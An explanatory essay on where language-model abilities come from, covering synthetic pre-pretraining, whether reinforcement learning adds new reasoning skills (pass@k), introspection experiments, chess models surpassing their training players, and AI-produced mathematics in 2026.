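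*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of simple procedures, including sorting, reversing and removing duplicates. It first used small diagnostic tasks with two-layer transformers. In one, the model saw 30 labels, each paired with a value, and had to recall the value of one label. Training on brackets beforehand raised accuracy from about 10% to 98%. Training on a cellular automaton did not help with this task, but it raised accuracy on adding numbers written backward from 76% to 91%. The procedures therefore seem to teach particular skills rather than a general ability to reason.

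The order of the tokens was essential, because the best procedure for each task gave no benefit when the researchers shuffled its sequences. Scrambling the trained weights within each layer also removed most of the benefit, so it did not come just from having weights of a suitable size.

Jiang and colleagues then pretrained larger models on real data after a short first phase on artificial data. These models reached the same loss with only 55% of the usual web text, 67% of the usual code, or 86% of the usual mathematics. The first phase used only 2 million tokens of artificial data for the web text and code models, and 10 million for the mathematics models. The advantage persisted in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, trained on up to 10.5 billion tokens.

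The two studies of automata and procedures differ on which layers hold the useful learning. Lee and colleagues found that resetting the attention layers after the first phase did the most damage, and that keeping the other layers made web text harder to learn. Jiang and colleagues found that the attention layers mattered most for pure code, but the other layers were more useful for ordinary language. Different kinds of artificial data may prepare different parts of the network.

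### Grammar or retrieval?

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues ran the largest test so far in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026). They compared five first phases of training, one of which used ordinary text as a control. Their models had 500 million to 7 billion parameters and trained on as many as 100 billion tokens of text. They tested the models on grammar, on ten general benchmarks such as reading comprehension and science questions, and on retrieval, the ability to find something in the preceding text. For the retrieval test, the models had to repeat a list of nouns from earlier in the prompt.

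In models with 3 billion parameters, the four artificial tasks changed the scores as follows, averaged over four mixtures of pretraining text. The noun list is scored by loss, so lower is better.

| First phase | General tests (points) | Grammar (points) | Loss on the noun list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing brackets | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| Brackets with markers showing which belong together | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
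| Neural cellular automata | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
| Removing duplicates | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

The control added only 0.2 points on the general tests. The benefit of crossing brackets also lasted through longer training. A 3-billion-parameter model with a bracket phase averaged 62.3 on the general tests after 63 billion tokens, while one without it averaged only 62.0 after 84 billion. With 7 billion parameters, the average gain was smaller, at 0.6 points, but persisted after 75.5 billion tokens.

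To find the cause of the gains, Yamaguchi and colleagues compared models of three sizes on all four mixtures. Crossing brackets improved retrieval in all 12 cases, and in 7 the gain exceeded the usual fluctuation during training. Grammar scores rose in 9 cases, but only one of those gains exceeded it. The gains on general tests were also largest where the answer depends on an earlier passage. The researchers conclude that the first phase teaches models to find a specific earlier position. Closing a bracket requires finding the one that opened it, and predicting a cell requires finding the same place in the previous grid. Removing duplicates requires only a record of which tokens have appeared, which may be why that task did not help.

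Retrieval is a better explanation than grammar, but it is probably incomplete. In the 3-billion-parameter run on web text alone, the model with a bracket phase scored 1.6 points higher on the general tests after 100 billion tokens, yet was slightly worse at repeating the list. Retrieval also doesn't explain why Jiang and colleagues found that removing duplicates was among the most helpful tasks for web text. The amount of practice might explain this, since Jiang and colleagues used a few million tokens and Yamaguchi and colleagues used about a billion. A model that trains that long on a narrow task may learn habits that are hard to undo.

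The gains nearly vanished without web text, falling on one mixture from 1.9 points to 0.2 when the researchers left only code and mathematics. Raising the share of mathematical text from 1.3% to 17% while keeping most of the web pages left the gain at 2.0 points, so the mathematical text itself did not cause the drop. Retrieval practice may be useful only to a model that also learns ordinary language. All ten general tests are in English, so a model trained without web pages may have lacked the vocabulary and everyday knowledge to benefit from better retrieval. Lee and colleagues did find lower perplexity on mathematics and code, which suggests that artificial data can help there in ways these tests don't measure.

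Most of the comparisons used one run per condition, and gains of about a point could be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain all of the gains, because they were consistent across model sizes and mixtures, although one mixture showed no gain at 3 billion parameters and a loss at 1 billion. Stern and colleagues add that Yamaguchi and colleagues never varied the starting weights, so better starting weights might remove some of the advantage.

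### Can artificial data replace text?

A developer has to decide whether computation is better used on artificial data or on text. Stern and colleagues gave every model the same total amount of computation and moved between 1 and 10% of it from text to brackets, automata or a retrieval task they designed. None of these gave a lower loss on text than using all the computation on text. This was true even when only 100 million tokens of text were available and the alternative was to repeat them. It was also true for an 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens, which did no better on a set of 22 general tests either.

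Artificial data did help when it was used in addition to the text and the text was very scarce. With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, both brackets and automata lowered the loss, even from the best starting weights. The benefit was gone by a billion tokens. This is consistent with the idea that a model learns something useful from artificial data that it would soon learn from text anyway.

Veitsman and colleagues worked with similarly small amounts of text and tried a broader range of data in the first phase of training. Of the non-linguistic data, piano music and artificial grammars lowered the loss on text most, and in the best cases models reached the usual final loss with about 60% of the usual tokens. It made no difference whether the artificial grammars used some words much more often than others, as real languages do. Music's success is good evidence that the useful structure doesn't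 have to be linguistic. But English Wikipedia lowered the loss far more than any of the artificial or musical data, and it was the only first phase that reliably improved scores on language tests in English and Dutch.

Models may also forget what they learn in the first phase. Stern and colleagues found that models got worse at predicting brackets and automata as soon as training on text began. A model could lose this ability and still keep the underlying retrieval skill, but the same thing happened when the first phase was code, which shares many words with ordinary text. Mixing in the artificial data throughout training prevented the forgetting but did not clearly make models better at predicting text.

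Structure without meaning is therefore enough to teach some abilities at most. A model can practice finding an earlier token or inferring a rule from examples on meaningless sequences, because both skills help predict them. But data from cellular automata doesn't include the capital of Italy or the French word for "key", and all of these models still learned almost everything else from text. In Lee and colleagues' main experiment on web text, automata supplied less than 2% of the tokens.

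Inferring what a character believes probably requires both a general skill and knowledge about people. Artificial sequences might teach a model to track outdated information, a general skill it seems to reuse for beliefs. To apply that skill to Sally and her marble, the model also has to know that people who have left a room cannot see what happens there, which it would have to learn from text.

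## What does later training add, and do human abilities set a limit?

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what someone has written. Later training can instead reward it for solving a problem, whatever words it uses, so this training might teach the model things that no text demonstrates. Or it might only make the model reliable at things it could already do occasionally.

### Reinforcement learning and pass@k

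Most of the argument is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming tasks with tests. A round of training goes roughly like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often eight, each with its own working.
2. A program gives each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
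3. The training procedure makes the tokens in above-average answers more probable and those in below-average answers less probable.

The model learns only from its own attempts. If all eight of its answers to a problem are wrong, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has only a 15% chance of getting at least one right answer in eight attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model therefore learns least from problems at the edge of its ability.

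To find out what a model can do at all, researchers give it many attempts. The measure pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p each time, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has ten problems. The base model solves five of them 20% of the time and the other five 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first five 80% of the time and never solves the other five.

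| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 40% |
| 4 | 33% | 50% |
| 16 | 62% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |

The trained model solves almost four times as many problems as the base model on the first attempt, but the base model solves more when it gets 16 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On six sets of mathematics problems, reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the first attempt, but the base models overtook the trained ones when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On a hard competition, the base model could solve nearly all the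 problems that the trained model could. In another experiment, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

With hundreds of attempts, a model may guess the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning for the hardest questions in a set of school math problems. The base model had answered 25 of these correctly at least once, and for 24 of them at least one solution had sound reasoning. Results were similar for programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests, but the models used there had already had other post-training before reinforcement learning.

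By contrast, distillation from a stronger model raised a model's score at every number of attempts, so post-training can add abilities when it brings in text from a more capable system. The dispute is about whether a model can also gain new abilities by training on its own attempts.

### Longer training and new combinations

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the result. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites two studies that found abilities the starting model did not show even when sampled many times.

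In one of them, *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instructions. The trained model could solve some puzzles that the starting model could not, no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were smallest where the starting model was already strong, which may be why tests on mathematics alone had missed them. But the starting model had already been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the study does not compare the trained model with one that had only been pretrained.

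Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented functions that change strings of letters, gave the functions meaningless names, and taught a model each one separately. Reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions then enabled the model to handle longer combinations, but fine-tuning it on its own correct answers to the same problems did not.

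Both sides can be right. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate to 95% per step, it will solve the long one 36% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but for any practical purpose the trained model has gained an ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) supports this view, arguing that reinforcement learning improves the model's performance on sub-tasks it can already solve, and so builds chains of reasoning that the base model did not produce.

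The dispute was still going on in late 2026. *What Broke & Why* (2026) states flatly that reinforcement learning does not expand what a model can do. In its experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model, pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the whole drop may come from a single problem. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) reports that, on tasks in which a model acts over many steps, post-trained models gain less from extra attempts than their base models do, even after reinforcement learning on a single kind of task. This result is more interesting because pretraining text contains much less of this behavior, so post-training might be expected to be essential.

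The measure, pass@k, is part of the problem. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) argues that crossing curves show training moving success from some problems to others rather than a fixed ceiling. In the ten-problem example, a trained model that still solved the hard problems 0.1% of the time would score 53% at 64 attempts, compared with 50% if it never solved them. No ordinary test could tell these scores apart, so a model that seems never to solve a problem may in fact solve it rarely. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) gives the opposite warning, that a better pass@k doesn't prove that a model can still do everything the base model could.

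Reinforcement learning on familiar kinds of problems seems mostly to make existing abilities reliable. There is a fairly good case that it can also build new combinations of them, provided that the model already succeeds at the parts often enough to earn some reward.

### A few decisions in each answer

If reinforcement learning only made probable answers more probable, one could get the same improvement without training by changing how answers are sampled. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a 4-billion-parameter base model on 120 problems from the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition. Under its sampling method, an answer twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. This helped on an easier test but gave no consistent gain on the AIME, at least with answers limited to 8,192 tokens.

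They then let the base model write while a version trained with reinforcement learning processed the same text. Whenever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, they inserted the trained model's choice. This happened at only about 4% of positions, and the first inserted token was always the opening word, "Alright".

| Who chose the tokens | Correct on first attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
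| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice wherever the two disagreed | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

The trained model's choices at those few positions recovered about 90% of its advantage. The base model wrote everything else, so it could evidently carry out most of the steps. But a small share of tokens can have a large effect, because each one changes what the base model writes next. The average answer grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217. The trained model also wrote "Wait" about 19 times as often as the base model, but inserting such words by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit.

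The combination also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. On these problems, the base model mostly lacked the ability to tell when to change course, and reinforcement learning added some of that ability.

### Habits that a base model needs first

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a useful habit only if the model sometimes shows it. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, using the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5, 7 and 10 can make 38 as (10 − 5) × 7 + 3.

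Researchers gave the same reinforcement learning to two base models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only about 30%. Before training, Qwen already tended to check its results and to abandon an approach that was not working, while Llama seldom did either. The researchers also tracked two other habits, setting intermediate goals and working backward from the target.

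To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on a small number of worked examples that showed them. Reinforcement learning then improved Llama about as much as Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked nearly as well, as long as they showed the habits, so Llama had not simply learned solutions. Examples of similar length without any reasoning did not help. Llama also caught up when the researchers instead continued its pretraining on mathematical web text that they had selected and rewritten to show more of these habits.

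What later training can do therefore depends partly on the pretraining data. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a 2025 study that varied the pretraining mixture. Reinforcement learning tended to concentrate on approaches the model had learned in pretraining, so different mixtures led to different behavior afterward. Weaknesses from pretraining can also persist. OpenAI's o1, for example, still decoded ciphers better when the answer was likely text.

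Countdown is a narrow game that requires a lot of trial and error, so the experiment may exaggerate how much backtracking matters. The priming examples also came from a stronger model. The experiment shows that a small amount of the right text can prepare a model for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show how a model with no stronger model to learn from would acquire such habits if its pretraining text lacked them.

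### Can a model detect its own internal states?

People often write about what they are thinking, but no pretraining text describes the internal states of the model being trained on it. The ability to detect those states would therefore be far from the objective of next-token prediction, and a good candidate for an ability that post-training adds.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested for introspection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded a model's internal activity as it processed a word, subtracted its average activity for other words, and treated the difference as the direction for the word's concept. He then added this direction to the model's internal state during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

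Naming the concept would prove little, since the added signal makes related words more probable. Lindsey therefore looked for cases where the model reported something unusual before writing any word that could reveal the concept. With the injection at the best strength and layer, Claude Opus 4.1 did this and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. It almost never reported an injected thought when nothing had been injected.

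The base models he tested often claimed to notice a thought when he had injected nothing, and their reports were of no use overall. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) likewise found that open models could detect injected thoughts after post-training but not before. They also found that suppressing the internal signal behind refusals made post-trained models detect injections much more often, so some post-training apparently hides an ability that other post-training brings out.

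It is still unclear whether post-training creates the ability. A base model continues a transcript, and "Yes, I notice something" is a guess about what some speaker in that transcript would say. The model might carry information about the disturbance but have no basis for connecting it to the speaker. Post-training gives the model a consistent role to answer from, which may be all it lacked. But a model that can't use the information in any of its answers doesn't have the ability in any useful sense.

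### Nolfi's human limit

Nolfi suggests that models trained on text can acquire only abilities that the people who wrote it possess, and will not develop "alien" ones unknown to humans. He reasons that language is a human product, shaped by what its speakers can think, so human abilities are enough to understand it. A model that has them all would therefore not need others.

Nolfi does not rule out superhuman performance. A model can combine the knowledge of many people and keep track of everything in a long text. Skill at one task may also improve performance on another. He cites an experiment in which a single network learned to play many Atari games by imitating a different expert at each, and then beat some of those experts.

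The weak point in the argument is the step from understanding a text to predicting it. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that prediction can be much harder than writing. Suppose an author multiplies two large primes and prints the product, followed by the primes. The author only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the primes has to factor the product. Tables of experimental results pose a similar problem, because the writer only recorded numbers that the experiment produced.

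Such text would reward an ability that its writers lacked, but that doesn't guarantee that training will produce the ability, as the map task showed. Chinchilla may be a better counterexample. After training mainly on text, it compressed recorded speech more tightly than a format designed for sound, and no person can predict a sound file byte by byte. Nolfi could answer that picking up a pattern from what came before is a human ability, and that Chinchilla only applied it to material that people can't read.

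The psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik argue for a tighter limit in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023). They compare language models to writing, print and libraries, which pass on what people have discovered but discover nothing themselves. In one of their tests, someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can use a ruler, a teapot or a stove. Rulers are usually found with compasses, but the teapot has a round base that can be traced. Children and adults usually chose the teapot, and the models of the time chose it less often. The gap was small for the best model, however, and the psychologists did not say it would last.

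### Playing better than the teachers

A model trained only to predict its data can outperform everyone in that data. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers only to predict the moves in chess games between people. Models trained on players rated up to 1,000 or up to 1,300 reached ratings of about 1,500. For the models trained on players rated up to 1,000, that is a lead of about 500 points over the best of those players, and a player with such a lead can expect to score about 95% against the weaker side.

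The improvement depends on how the software picks a move from the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, changes them as follows:

new probability ∝ (original probability)^(1/T)

Suppose that in some position 40% of weak players find the best move, and the rest divide evenly among six different mistakes. At a temperature of 1, the model imitates these players and plays the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5 it plays the best move 73% of the time, and close to 0 it almost always does. A low temperature works like a majority vote, which removes the errors that individual players make.

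A vote fails when most of the voters make the same mistake. If half the players make the same bad move and 40% play the right one, a low temperature makes the model play the bad move every time. So the training data must come from players who make different mistakes. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, and the researchers attributed this to too little diversity in its data.

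Nolfi allows for this kind of superhuman performance, in which a model outperforms the players it learned from. In each position, the model plays a move that many weak players would also have found. It makes fewer mistakes than they do, but it has no strategy that was missing from their games.

### The mathematics of 2026

In 2026, AI systems solved problems that no person had solved. By July, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, they had made significant contributions on their own, including one on the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its model fully solved 63% of the problems and settled special cases of another 27%. It adds that OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs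 within days. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about a function that is closely tied to how the prime numbers are spaced.

By early December, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, sees no precedent for this in the history of science. Leech and colleagues count only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results (21%) as counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general statement and that might take little more than a fast search to find.

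No text contained these proofs, so such systems must do more than transmit what people already know. This does not mean they have a new kind of ability. People have proved theorems for well over two thousand years, and doing it better is a higher level of a known ability.

Some of the proofs also used recognizably human methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he found one of his favorite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions deeply creative. Another of the October papers made partial progress toward the Riemann hypothesis by proving that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

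Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, nevertheless credits the papers with clever new ideas and expects mathematicians to do many new things with them once they understand them. If people can understand and use the ideas, the ability behind them is probably not alien in Nolfi's sense. But Nolfi doesn't say how finely to divide abilities. A single new method of proof would refute him if every method counts as a separate ability, but hardly any result in mathematics could if "proving theorems" is a single ability.

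These results don't directly test Nolfi's claim, which concerns models that learn passively from text. He contrasts those models with AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself and found strategies that no human player had known, and he sees no such limit on learning by trial and error. The models that solved the open problems have almost certainly had a great deal of reinforcement learning, which suits mathematics well because a program can check many of the answers. To find out how much of the ability came from text, researchers would have to give the base models the same problems and a very large number of attempts, but the companies have not released those models.
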